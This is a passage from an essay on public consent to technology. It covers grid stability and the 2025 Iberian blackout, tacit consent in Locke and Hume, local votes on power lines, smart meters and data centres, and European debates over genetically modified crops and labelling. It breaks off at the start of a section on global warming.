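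Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that swings back and forth between electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, so voltages tend to rise when, for instance, rooftop panels meet much of the local demand on a sunny day. Operators can then use power stations or large coils called shunt reactors to absorb reactive power.

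### Wheels and bicycles

Most popular explanations of the grid concern frequency. Denholm and colleagues compare the generators to a wheel that keeps turning, and the loss of a power plant to a driver easing off the accelerator, which slows the car. Inside Energy's *IE Questions* (2015) describes a cyclist who must hold a steady speed on a hill that gets steeper when people turn on their air conditioners. In a longer version, ten friends ride a tandem, each representing a power plant and all pedalling at the same rate.

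In an earlier version of the tandem analogy, from *Explaining Power System Operation to Nonengineers* (Söder, 2002), a steady speed represents the frequency and keeping the bicycle upright represents the voltage. *The Electrical System as a Tandem Bicycle* (Fassbinder and De Wachter, 2005) instead uses the tension in the chain to represent voltage, and a passenger leaning to one side to represent a customer's demand for reactive power. Another rider has to lean the other way or the bicycle will fall over, but the leaning "doesn't influence the tension on the chain". Anyone who reasons from this version will conclude that reactive power has no effect on voltage, which is false. Fassbinder and De Wachter did warn that parts of their analogy were inaccurate.

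A reader who knew both bicycle analogies might also wrongly suppose that inertia keeps the voltage steady. Denholm and colleagues write that inertia lets a cyclist stop pedalling and coast without falling over, and in Söder's tandem analogy, staying upright represents voltage.

### What failed in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting off more than 50 million people. Some parts of Spain had no power for 16 hours. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (Wang, Montanari and Motter, 2026) attributes at least eight deaths to disrupted medical care.

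People began arguing about what caused the blackout before anyone knew. Solar power had been supplying more than half of Spain's electricity, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) describes how quickly newspapers and politicians took this as the explanation. The Daily Telegraph's front page announced "Net-zero blamed for blackout chaos", although none of the experts quoted in the article blamed net zero. Other commentators pointed to a lack of inertia, and the Financial Times explained how spinning metal steadies a grid. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said that people who saw a need for more nuclear power were "either lying or showing ignorance". Lion Hirth, an energy researcher, wrote that it was "a possibility, but not a certainty" that extra inertia would have prevented the blackout.

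In March 2026 an expert panel published the official European findings on the blackout. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, had set up the panel with 49 members from grid operators and regulators. Experts from two operators that the blackout had not affected led it. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the collapse to a combination of factors, most of which involved voltage.

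In the half hour before the blackout, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When some of them cut their output just after 12:32, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose further.

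Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a second-by-second account of the rest. At 12:32:57 the high voltage triggered the protection on a transformer near Granada, which disconnected, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later, plants near Badajoz producing 727 megawatts disconnected, followed almost at once by another 928 megawatts in other provinces. Each loss left the grid less able to absorb reactive power, which raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:24 the grid had lost its last link to France.

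Some conventional power stations that should have helped to hold the voltage down absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and the rules set no financial penalty for this. Operators had spare shunt reactors but had to connect them by hand, and there was no time. The emergency system disconnected customers as designed, but it was built mainly to handle a falling frequency and could not stop a collapse that began with high voltage.

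The panel also tested the argument about inertia. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes its conclusion that "even with significantly higher inertia values", Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe. So people who blamed a lack of inertia were wrong about the main cause. Those who said renewables played no part were not quite right either, because the way wind and solar plants handled reactive power had helped the voltage to rise. The plants could have helped to control the voltage, but nobody had required them to. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had already noticed this gap in the rules and was waiting for the regulator to approve a new one.

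Here is how the analogies fare when someone uses them to work out what should happen after a group of power plants drops out:

| Analogy | What stands for voltage | What a listener would expect | What happened in Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning wheel | Nothing | The wheel slows, and a heavier one would slow less | The frequency did fall, but only after the voltage had risen |
| Tandem, Fassbinder and De Wachter | Tension in the chain | The tension drops | The voltage rose |
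| Tandem, Söder | Staying upright | The bicycle may topple if the lost riders were balancing the others | Close to this |

Losing a power station often lowers the voltage, so the second analogy is reasonable for ordinary failures. It was misleading for this blackout because the lost plants had been absorbing reactive power. There is no evidence that anyone misjudged the blackout because of the bicycle analogy. But someone who knew only the analogies about speed would naturally have asked whether Spain had enough heavy machines, and would have had no reason to ask who checked that power stations met their voltage obligations. The second question takes less physics to understand, and a citizen or journalist could have put it to a minister.

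Wang and colleagues still think frequency deserves more attention. They accept that rising voltage caused the first failures, but argue that a frequency disturbance then separated Spain's grid from France's. In their simulations, quadrupling the inertia slowed the disturbance's spread to 36 percent of its original speed. This is compatible with the panel's finding, since slowing a collapse does not always prevent it. The simulations also start after the first plants have failed, so they cannot show whether more inertia would have kept the rising voltage from disconnecting those plants.

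The panel's findings did not end the dispute over blame. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), Red Eléctrica had accused some power stations of failing to absorb reactive power and others of disconnecting when they should not have. The head of the large utilities' association replied in June 2026, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). He said that on the day of the blackout Red Eléctrica had run the grid with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, meaning generators that spin in step with the grid, and had not acted on repeated warnings about voltage. Each side has an interest in blaming the other, and the panel left liability to national authorities.

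The public at least has an account of the failure, published less than a year later by people with the expertise to contradict the operator. Voters have nothing comparable for most nuclear accidents. The delegation is still weak in places. González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* that the regulator warned in October 2026 that nobody had ever fully tested the procedure for restoring power.

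### The man carried aboard asleep

Few of the people who lost power that day had agreed to Spain's rules on reactive power, or knew the rules existed. They had only used electricity. The obvious way to count that use as agreement is to call it tacit consent, which is permission that others infer from what a person does.

In the Second Treatise of Government (1689), Locke wrote that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws for as long as they enjoy it. This applied whether the person owned an estate, took lodgings for a week or merely travelled on the highway. Someone who had given only tacit consent could sell their property and join another commonwealth. By the same reasoning, customers accept the grid by using it and could refuse it by disconnecting.

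David Hume attacked this argument in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He wrote that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice about leaving the country. Hume compared saying that the peasant consents by staying to saying that a man freely consents to a captain's authority by remaining aboard a ship, even though others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left.

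Electricity customers are in much the same position. Most were born into homes that already had a connection, and people who depend on a ventilator at home could die if they were disconnected. A family with enough money and a suitable roof can now buy solar panels and batteries and leave the grid. But tenants in a block of flats usually can't do this, and a family that leaves still depends on the grid whenever it visits a hospital or makes a phone call.

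Most households sign a contract with an electricity supplier, as a defender of tacit consent could point out. This is express consent, and it is a good reason for them to pay their bills. But the contract concerns price and supply, so signing it does not mean approving the voltage limits or the route of a power line.

Silence can amount to consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who announces a new time for a meeting and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, they have all agreed, because they knew he was asking, had time to answer and could easily have objected. None of this is true of someone switching on a kettle. Nobody has asked them how the grid should be run, so using electricity cannot count as agreeing to the way it is run.

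Hume thought that governments had authority whether or not anyone had consented, because society could not survive unless people obeyed them. That argument works fairly well for the grid, and explains why customers should put up with a power cut when operators need it to prevent a larger one. But it supports any grid that works tolerably well, so we can't use it to determine which possible grid a public has authorized.

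### When people could say no

Maine's 2021 vote against a transmission line meets Simmons's conditions much better than daily use does, but it came late. Opponents had gathered enough signatures to put a question about the line on the 2020 ballot. The state's highest court removed it because it would have ordered the utilities commission to reverse a particular decision, which the judges did not consider lawmaking. The developer began building in January 2021, ten months before the vote, and could later argue that it had gained the right to finish the line.

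The opponents lost on their other arguments too. ENR's *Maine Court Upholds Leases for Paused $1B Hydropower Line* reports that in November 2022 the court ruled that the referendum could not retroactively cancel the developer's leases on public land. According to *2021 Maine Question 1*, a challenge to the federal permits failed in March 2025, less than a year before the line opened. The courts had good reason to protect a company that had relied on its permits, since few people would build anything if a later vote could always stop them. But this means the public can lose the right to refuse a power line while people are still trying to exercise that right.

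The Dutch had more success with smart meters, which send a household's consumption readings to the network company. The government wanted to make them compulsory, with a fine of up to 17,000 euros or six months in prison for anyone who refused. The meters would have recorded electricity use every 15 minutes, often enough to suggest when people were at home or asleep. Legal scholars at Tilburg University, writing for the national consumers' association, concluded that compulsory meters would probably violate the right to privacy. In April 2009 the Senate refused to pass the plan, and parliament eventually approved a law that let households decline a smart meter or have one that sent no regular readings.

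A household can refuse a smart meter, unlike a power line, without deciding for its neighbours. In 2011 Maine's utilities commission let customers of Central Maine Power, the utility behind the transmission line, refuse smart meters if they paid a monthly fee. A fee may be fair if refusing creates costs, but it makes refusal easier for the rich than for the poor.

The latest disputes concern data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a proposed data centre campus that would have used city water. Residents had crowded into public meetings to object to its water and electricity use and the secrecy around it. The developer then changed the cooling system to use much less water and pursued the project outside the city limits. In December the state's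 utility regulators approved an agreement to supply it with electricity. About a week later the council of Chandler, near Phoenix, unanimously refused to rezone land for another data centre. Residents there had long complained about the hum of existing ones.

Elected councils made both decisions, so these were cases of delegation rather than direct votes, though the councillors had to face the residents in person. Tucson's decision bound only the city, which could withhold its water but had no power over a county site or the state's regulators.

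### Pylons, meters and voltage rules

In all these cases people objected to something they could see, hear or expect to pay for. GBH's *Developers have right to finish transmission line to Mass., Maine jury says* (2023) describes critics' anger over a new 53-mile section through the woods. The Dutch objected to a device in their homes, and residents in Arizona objected to noise and the use of water and electricity. None of the disputes was about how operators keep the frequency and voltage steady.

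The Dutch case fits the pattern less well because people objected to the flow of data, which is as invisible as reactive power. But they could easily picture what somebody might learn from the readings. The Iberian argument is a more serious exception because newspapers and politicians argued about inertia, which belongs to the control system. They did so only after the system had failed, though, and mostly as part of an older quarrel about solar and nuclear power.

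These are only a handful of cases, and people may contest the visible parts only because those are the parts they get a chance to contest. A power line needs permits and a data centre needs land, so there are hearings to attend. Red Eléctrica's proposed voltage rule was waiting for a regulator's approval, and few people outside the industry would have known. If an operator decided to let AI run part of its control room, the public might hear as little about it. People's silence about the control system therefore doesn't show that they trust it or are indifferent to it.

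Voters could help decide how much reliability is worth, even though they couldn't usefully choose the settings of a shunt reactor. In December 2026, SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* reported on a study that simulated billions of possible failures in the European grid. The researchers found that blackouts could become more likely as the grid approaches zero carbon emissions, but that spending an extra 1.1 to 2.5 billion euros a year, about 2 percent of the current cost of Europe's electricity system, could reduce the risk. Voters could judge whether to spend that money if somebody told them how many blackouts it would be likely to prevent.

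## Refusal: genetically modified crops and food

People have had more chances to refuse genetic modification than to refuse the technology in an electricity grid's control room, because shoppers can leave a food on the shelf and voters can ban a crop. Many Europeans rejected genetically modified food while knowing little about genetics. Their lack of knowledge matters if refusing a technology requires as much understanding as permitting it.

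### From crossing to editing

Breeders changed genes long before anyone knew what a gene was. They cross two plants of the same or closely related species, grow the offspring and keep the best. In the twentieth century they also began treating seeds with radiation or chemicals to alter their DNA at random, then looking for useful changes. Switzerland requires ordinary variety testing for such plants but no special authorization, according to naturalsciences.ch's *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*.

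In classical genetic modification, scientists usually copy a gene from another organism, insert it into plant cells and grow whole plants from the cells that have taken it up. The older methods did not let them choose where in the plant's DNA the gene went. Bt maize carries a gene from a soil bacterium and makes a protein that kills certain insects. Other modified crops survive a weedkiller that farmers can spray over the whole field.

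Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place. The most common method, CRISPR/Cas, works in three steps:

1. Scientists design a short guide molecule that matches the stretch of DNA they want to change.
2. The guide leads an enzyme to that stretch, and the enzyme cuts the DNA.
3. The cell repairs the cut, often losing or adding a few letters, which can switch a gene off.

Scientists can also supply a template for the repair to rewrite a short stretch of DNA or insert a whole gene, but they seldom do so in crops. According to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026), 92 percent of the edits reported in plants are small changes that add no new gene. Standard tests usually cannot tell such edits from natural mutations.

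### Scalpels and monsters

Supporters often present genetic modification as a continuation of breeding. People who accept the analogy will conclude that modified crops are as safe as ordinary ones and need no rules of their own. But ordinary breeding does not guarantee safety. American breeders had to withdraw a new potato, the Lenape, around 1970 because it contained too much of a natural toxin. The analogy also fits Bt maize much less well than it fits a small edit, because Bt maize carries a bacterial gene that no farmer could have introduced by crossing plants.

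People have compared gene editing to tools. Regnault-Roger and colleagues mention "molecular scissors" and a "surgical scalpel" for CRISPR/Cas, and a "blacksmith's hammer" for the older methods. Newer techniques that rewrite single letters of DNA have been compared to a pencil. All these tools except the hammer suggest that the DNA changes only where the scientist intends. That is mostly true, but the enzyme sometimes cuts a similar stretch elsewhere, and the scissors analogy leaves out that the cell repairs the cut in its own way. Listeners may also conclude that a precise change must be safe, but a precise edit can still lead farmers to spray more weedkiller.

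Opponents compared genetically modified food to Frankenstein's monster. Paul Lewis, an English professor in Boston, coined "Frankenfood" in a letter to the New York Times in 1992, and British newspapers later warned of "Frankenstein food". The comparison suggests that scientists have made something unnatural that will escape and turn on them. Pollen and seeds do travel, so escape is a reasonable concern for some crops, but the comparison doesn't help anyone judge whether a modified tomato is safe to eat. People also tend to forget that in Mary Shelley's novel, the creature becomes violent after its maker abandons it and everyone else rejects it. Read that way, the novel is about a man who won't take responsibility for what he has made, and many Europeans expressed a similar worry when researchers asked them about modified crops.

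### Britain holds a debate

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow modified crops commercially. Protesters had attacked its field trials, and an advisory commission had urged it to consult the public. The government responded with GM Nation?, a debate that ran for six weeks that summer. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) describe how it worked in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*. There were more than 600 meetings open to anyone, and an estimated 20,000 people attended. The organizers collected 36,553 feedback forms, about half of them through a website. They also recruited 77 people for ten small groups, each of which met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, the members researched the subject on their own and kept diaries.

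As the debate ended, the polling company MORI began interviewing a representative sample of 1,363 people for the University of East Anglia. MORI's *GM Food* gives the survey results, and the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes the views of the people who took part in the debate:

| Source | Who took part | What they thought |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback forms | Anyone who chose to fill one in | Just over half wanted no modified crops in Britain under any circumstances |
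| Survey | A representative sample | 36 percent opposed modified food, 13 percent supported it, 39 percent did neither, and 11 percent didn't know or didn't answer |
| Small groups | 77 people with no great involvement in the dispute | Against early commercial growing, but for delay and not a permanent ban |

The difference arose mainly because people with strong opinions are more likely to spend an evening at a public meeting. The questions also differed. The one on the form was about growing crops in any circumstances, while the one in the survey was about food and offered a middle answer, which more people chose than any other. When people were asked in the same survey whether modified food was acceptable, 40 percent called it unacceptable and 27 percent acceptable, so opinion looked firmer on both sides.

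The 39 percent in the middle were not necessarily content, or even undecided. In the whole sample, 85 percent thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, but at least four in ten saw possible benefits for consumers and for the environment. Someone who holds both views has a reason to answer "neither". In all three sources, few people wanted the crops soon. The sources differ on how many had refused them for good and how many had not yet given permission.

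The small groups became more worried about risks as they learned more, and by the second meeting they felt almost completely uncertain about long-term effects on health. They also became more convinced of some benefits, especially in medicine. This counts against the "deficit model", the belief that people oppose a technology because they don't know the facts. But the groups had only 77 people, who chose their own reading during a national dispute, so their responses can't show the effect of knowledge alone. In a 2019 study by the psychologist Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues, students spent five weeks learning the science behind modified food and became more favourable to it. The British groups could also read newspapers and learn about the companies involved, so both results may be right.

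Rowe and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, criticized it because the participants did not represent the public and were more negative about modified food than the population as a whole. They also said that the organizers had too little time and began preliminary workshops before giving the evaluators a final list of the debate's aims. The government had pledged to take laypeople's views into account (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*), but the evaluators found that the debate had little influence on policy. In March 2004 the government approved one modified maize in principle. Its maker, Bayer, gave it up within weeks, saying that the conditions made the crop unprofitable.

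The evaluators' criticism is fair if the forms were supposed to measure public opinion. But the forms had some value as a protest, since democracies normally take notice when thousands of people care enough to turn up. The organizers confused the two purposes by inviting everybody and then treating the result as representative of the nation.

### "It's just like BSE!"

Between September 1998 and October 1999, researchers on an EU-funded project called PABE held 55 discussion sessions in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain. Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) report in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* that participants often couldn't say how genetic modification differed from grafting a plant in the garden. Some assumed that tasteless supermarket tomatoes were already modified. Participants with scientific training in other fields did no better. But participants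 knew they lacked this knowledge and readily admitted it.

They argued from what they had seen institutions do. The commonest example was BSE, or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle in the 1980s. Ministers had assured the public that beef was safe until March 1996, when the government announced that people had probably caught a similar disease from eating it. Participants also cited contaminated animal feed, pesticides and pollution from cars. Marris and colleagues list the lessons people had drawn from these affairs, and separately the questions they asked about modified crops. Several of them match:

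| Lesson from BSE and similar affairs | Question about modified crops |
|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee every long-term effect of a new product | "Have potential long-term consequences been assessed? How?" |
| People break or ignore safety rules through incompetence, fraud or lack of means | "Can controls imposed by regulatory authorities be applied effectively?" |
| Institutions take important decisions "without us, above us" | "Who decided that they should be developed and how?" |
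| Economic interests tend to win, especially those of big firms | "Who will benefit from their use?" |

Participants also concluded that decision-makers never admit uncertainty and "just keep telling us that 'it is safe'". They took it for granted that science could not predict everything and did not demand a world without risk, but they distrusted officials who denied the uncertainty.

In this analogy BSE is the base and modified crops are the target. The argument concerns how officials and companies behave when they introduce something new, which laypeople know much more about than genetics. BSE spread when farmers fed cattle the processed remains of other cattle, which has no biological connection with inserting a gene into a crop. A scientist who pointed this out would be right but would not have addressed the argument.

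The analogy holds only in part. Food companies had begun using modified soya in everyday products, mostly without labels, before many Europeans had heard of it, which fits the lesson about decisions from above. But European governments stopped authorizing new modified crops in 1998 and 1999 without waiting for proof that the crops caused harm, so they did not repeat the delay over BSE. Participants might have replied that governments acted only because of the public outcry, which fits another of their lessons.

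People could also have compared modified crops with modified medicines. Participants thought better of genetically modified medicines, partly because they believed that medicines were tested more strictly and that patients got more information. Someone who expected crop regulators to behave like medicines regulators would have been much less worried. People could not tell from either comparison which kind of regulator Europe had for crops. They would need to know who paid for the safety tests, who could see the results and what happened to companies that broke the rules. BSE was also not evidence that modified food was harmful, and most scientists regard the modified foods on sale as safe to eat.

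Participants also knew some useful biology. They pointed out that bees fly from field to field, and asked how long insects would take to develop resistance to Bt maize. Several pests have since become resistant. According to Marris and colleagues, early official risk assessments left out some of the effects that participants asked about, and regulators examined them only after the controversy began.

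The results were surprisingly similar in all five countries. Every group had followed the same discussion guide, which might explain the similarity. The researchers considered this explanation and rejected it, but only a different team could properly test it. Focus groups also can't measure how many people in a country hold a view. Participants became more hostile as the sessions went on, and they might have been calmer if someone had been there to answer their questions.

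### Knowing least and feeling surest

*Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, a 2019 study by Philip Fernbach and others, found that the strongest opponents combined high confidence with low scores, unlike the modest PABE participants. The pattern appeared in a representative American sample and again in the United States, France and Germany.

The test covered general science, and five of its statements were about genetics, for example that all plants and animals have DNA. Each answer earned between minus 3 and 3 points. Among people with milder views, those who thought they knew more usually did know more. The relationship reversed only at high levels of opposition. So the finding doesn't apply to opponents in general, and it wouldn't have applied to most of the ambivalent people in the PABE groups.

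Fernbach, Nicholas Light and three new colleagues reported in 2022 that the strongest opponents of the scientific consensus on seven issues, including vaccination and nuclear power, also combined little knowledge with high confidence. These are correlations, so people may oppose modified food because they misunderstand it, or they may feel well informed because they have spent years arguing against it.

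Marris and colleagues had already called it a "myth" that ignorance of scientific facts is the main cause of opposition. The test results cannot refute them, because the test didn't cover how regulators work or how companies had behaved. A person might fail it and still have good reasons to doubt official assurances. But false beliefs about genetics sometimes do matter. Someone who refuses a modified tomato because they think ordinary tomatoes contain no genes loses that reason once corrected, whereas a genetics lesson doesn't address another person's distrust of the regulator. Overconfidence makes the false belief harder to correct because, as with the illusion of explanatory depth, people who feel they already understand a subject are less likely to look anything up.

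### Switzerland votes for a pause

On 27 November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops and keeping genetically modified farm animals. Swissinfo's *Swiss back GM moratorium and Sunday shopping* reports that 55.7 percent voted yes, on a turnout of 42 percent, and that the ban won in all 26 cantons. Its supporters said they did not oppose research and wanted more time to consider the risks. The government replied that existing law was strict enough and that the ban might harm Swiss biotechnology. No Swiss farmer was growing a modified crop at the time, so the ban cost them little.

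In a survey after the vote, 68 percent of those who had voted mistakenly thought the proposal was a general ban on gene technology, while just under a third correctly said that it concerned Swiss agriculture (Hirter and Linder 2005, *Analyse der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. Nov. 2005*). Supporters and opponents of the proposal misunderstood it equally often.

Some people also voted no by mistake. Thirteen percent of the no voters surveyed gave opposition to gene technology as their reason, although a no vote was a vote against the ban. If the same was true of all 896,482 no voters, about 117,000 people voted against their own wishes, and support for the ban was closer to 61 percent. This estimate is rough because the survey included only 213 no voters.

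Most voters were wrong about what the law covered, so the vote looks bad by the standard of informed consent. But their mistakes probably did not change the result. Someone willing to ban all gene technology would presumably have accepted a narrower ban on crops. And 73 percent of voters, including 55 percent of those who voted no, agreed that a pause made sense because many questions were still open. Support might well have been higher if more people had known they were voting only on a pause in farming.

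Voters approved the ban for five years, but Parliament has extended it several times. The latest extension, in June 2025, moved the end date to the end of 2030, when the ban will have lasted 25 years. Swissinfo reports that Parliament extended it this time because a new law on plant breeding would not be ready. Parliament made these extensions on the voters' behalf, although opponents could have tried to force a popular vote on them by collecting signatures, as they can with other federal laws. SECB's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, from the Swiss government's expert committee on biosafety, notes that the ban does not cover field trials or the sale of modified food. The authorities have approved three modified maize varieties and one modified soya for sale.

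### Does refusing take as much understanding as permitting?

A patient's mistaken refusal of surgery still stands, but that rule doesn't automatically carry over to a ban on crops. Somebody who thinks that voters also need less understanding to refuse than to permit could argue as follows:

1. People who want to change what everyone grows or eats owe the others a good reason, while people who want to leave things as they are owe none.
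2. Refusing leaves people with risks they already know.
3. A refusal is easier to take back than a permission.
4. People can tell that nobody has given them a good reason, even if they don't understand the technology.

A shopper who refuses to buy genetically modified food doesn't owe anyone a reason. A ban is different, because it stops farmers from sowing seed they want to sow. Rawls and other philosophers who hold that coercive laws need a justification would ask supporters of the ban to give the farmers one. The farmers in turn owe their neighbours an explanation if pollen from the new crop will drift into other fields. Both sides therefore need reasons, and existing farming is not exempt just because it came first.

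Whether refusing leaves people with familiar risks depends on who they are. Europeans with full supermarkets knew roughly what they would eat if they refused modified crops. Going without is more dangerous for children who lack vitamin A, for whom scientists developed a modified rice. European voters would not suffer if that rice came late. PABE participants thought such aims were good but doubted that companies would achieve them, and resented the promise to "feed the world" as a marketing ploy. They may have been right about the marketing, but we can't judge from that whether the rice works.

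A refusal is often easier to reverse than an approval. The Swiss parliament could let the moratorium lapse in 2030 and farmers could sow modified seed the next spring, whereas nobody can collect all the pollen from a crop that has spread its genes to wild plants. Such spread is much less of a problem for crops with no wild relatives nearby. Refusing can also do permanent damage. A child who goes blind while a government waits for more evidence will still be blind when the ban ends, and researchers who leave the country may not come back.

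The argument is strongest on whether laypeople can tell that a good reason is missing. The PABE participants asked what modified crops were for and who would be responsible for any harm. A company that can't answer such questions has failed to make its case, and people can see that without knowing any genetics. In MORI's survey, only 19 percent felt confident that the British government regulated modified food adequately, and people could base that judgement on how it had handled BSE. But someone can use the same argument to refuse anything, including vaccines with a long record of safety. Distrust justifies a refusal only if it comes from relevant experience and a good enough answer would end it.

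On this argument, how much people need to understand before deciding on a technology depends more on how easily they can reverse the decision than on whether they say yes or no. They can reasonably refuse for now without understanding how the technology works, provided they know what they are refusing, who will go without it and when somebody will review the question. A permanent refusal needs more than this, because it assumes that no future evidence could make the technology worth having. By this standard, the small groups in Britain, who wanted a delay, had a better case than the people who wrote on their forms that nobody should ever grow the crops. Permission that people can withdraw also needs less understanding than permission they can't.

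### Labels

Labels let each shopper refuse modified food without deciding for everyone else, so food is one of the few areas where something like individual informed consent could work. Two products from the 1990s suggest that having this choice affects how people react. British supermarkets sold a tomato paste labelled as made from modified tomatoes, and it caused little controversy at first. Protests grew after American soya arrived in Europe with modified and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not choose between them. People may have cared less about the safety of the beans than about not being asked.

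The best-known test of labelling comes from Vermont, which in July 2016 became the first US state to make labels on modified food compulsory. Congress replaced the state's law with a weaker national one within weeks, but many companies had already changed their packaging. The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys from before and after the labels appeared, and reported in 2018 that opposition to modified food had fallen by 19 percent in Vermont relative to the rest of the country. Critics of labelling had predicted the opposite, because they expected shoppers to read the label as a warning.

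Vermont is a small state, and opposition might have fallen there partly because campaigners had just won a long fight. A government could also easily misuse the result by introducing labels to reduce opposition, which would be seeking acceptance rather than consent. The case for labels as a form of consent would be just as strong if opposition had risen, because shoppers would then have used the information to refuse.

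Labels give shoppers only a limited way to consent. A shopper who reads "contains genetically modified soya" learns the source of an ingredient but not whether it carries any risk. EU rules do not require a label on milk or meat from animals that ate modified feed. Labels also can't protect anyone from the effects of growing a crop, since insect-killing maize affects local insects whoever buys the flour. PABE participants seemed to understand these limits. They wanted labels partly so that they could boycott modified food to "send a message" to manufacturers, and partly so that authorities could trace products that turned out to be harmful.

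Boycotts, and the fear of them, can also take the choice away from other people. By 2001 large European food chains had promised to keep modified ingredients out of at least their own brands, so a shopper who liked the cheaper tomato paste could no longer buy it. In the Swiss survey, 84 percent of those who voted for the ban also agreed that consumers should be free to choose between modified and ordinary products. Hirter and Linder called this paradoxical, and suggested that these voters were thinking of consumers deciding together at the ballot box. But some of them may have known that the ban did not cover imported food, in which case their views did not conflict.

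### Europe's new law on edited plants

In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the existing law on genetically modified organisms, even if the edit was tiny. The EU has now changed that law. According to the European Commission, the new regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the old rules continue until it starts to apply on 17 July 2028.

The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories of edited plant. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that could have come about through conventional breeding, and are exempt from most of the rules on genetically modified organisms. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes. They will still need a risk assessment, an authorization and a label, and any member country may ban their cultivation.

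Lawmakers have thus turned the analogy with breeding into a legal test. The test makes sense as far as the DNA is concerned, because it would be odd to regulate a mutation a scientist made on purpose more strictly than the same mutation caused by radiation. Robinson and Antoniou (2026), in *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou*, object that the law's criteria are not enough by themselves to show that a plant could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. Robinson's organization campaigns against genetic modification, but geneticists can check the objection.

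The law departs from the analogy in one respect, by excluding from category 1 any plant edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide, however small the change. Although breeders have produced herbicide-tolerant crops without genetic engineering, this exclusion has more to do with how farmers will use the plant than with how scientists made it. PABE participants had asked about use in the 1990s, wondering whether herbicide-resistant soya would lead farmers to spray more.

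Under the new rules, shoppers lose the label on food made from category 1 plants, although seed bags must carry one and a public database will list the varieties. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), published on the day of the Parliament's vote, accused lawmakers of abolishing consumers' minimum rights. Food labels could depend on paperwork and inspections, as organic labels do, so supporters of the law make a weak case if they reply that no laboratory could reliably enforce a label when an edit looks the same as a natural mutation. They can make a better case that strict rules favour large companies. Regnault-Roger and colleagues put the cost of getting a modified crop approved in the EU at tens of millions of euros, which small breeders can't afford, so people who distrust big agricultural firms have some reason to welcome the change.

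Elected governments and an elected parliament passed the law after three years of argument and several public consultations. Citizens thus authorized it through their representatives, and those who dislike it can vote for parties that would change it, but they can't easily refuse the food as individuals. Buying organic will be the simplest way to avoid edited plants, because organic farmers may not use either category. Swiss shoppers may have more choice. Under a draft law that the Swiss government put out for consultation in 2025, every edited plant would need an environmental risk assessment, and consumers would have to be able to recognize the products in the shop.

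## Trusting experts without understanding them

Many of the Europeans who distrusted genetically modified crops were judging regulators and companies, because they could not judge the science. This is second-order assessment, judging whether a source deserves trust instead of judging its claims. If people can do this well, they may not need to understand a technology before they authorize it.

Technical policies should be based on good science and be democratically legitimate, but most voters cannot tell good science from bad. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that such policies can still be legitimate as long as citizens can reliably tell which experts are trustworthy and whether those experts agree. She thought citizens could do this, assuming only that they had a high school education, could use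 the web, and would look no further than the first few search results and their prominent links.

### What to look for in an expert

Anderson's criteria cover expertise, honesty, responsibility and consensus. She ranked expertise on eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom. Above them are people with a science degree in a distant subject, then scientists with doctorates in other fields, then statisticians who check another field's statistics, then people trained in the field itself. The top three levels are for scientists who regularly publish in the field, those whose findings other experts build on, and the field's leaders. Laypeople should give these three levels much more weight than the rest.

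Experts can be dishonest without lying if they report only some of what they believe. Warning signs of dishonesty include funding from someone with a stake in the answer, faked data, quotations taken out of context and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

Responsible experts answer criticism from others who know the subject. They don't refuse to share data without a good reason, go to the press before making their case to colleagues, or keep repeating a claim that someone has refuted. Anderson imagined a person who insists that no fossils link one species to another, and who just repeats this when a palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged animal to modern whales. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that this is no answer. But if the person had falsely replied that two of the fossils were reptiles, it would have sounded like a proper answer.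 It is therefore easier to spot stubborn people than skilful ones with this test, and a company with a good press office should pass it easily.

Laypeople can check whether experts agree by looking for reviews of the published research, surveys of experts and statements by scientific academies. Anderson advised them to suspend judgement until there is a consensus.

### Looking up global warming

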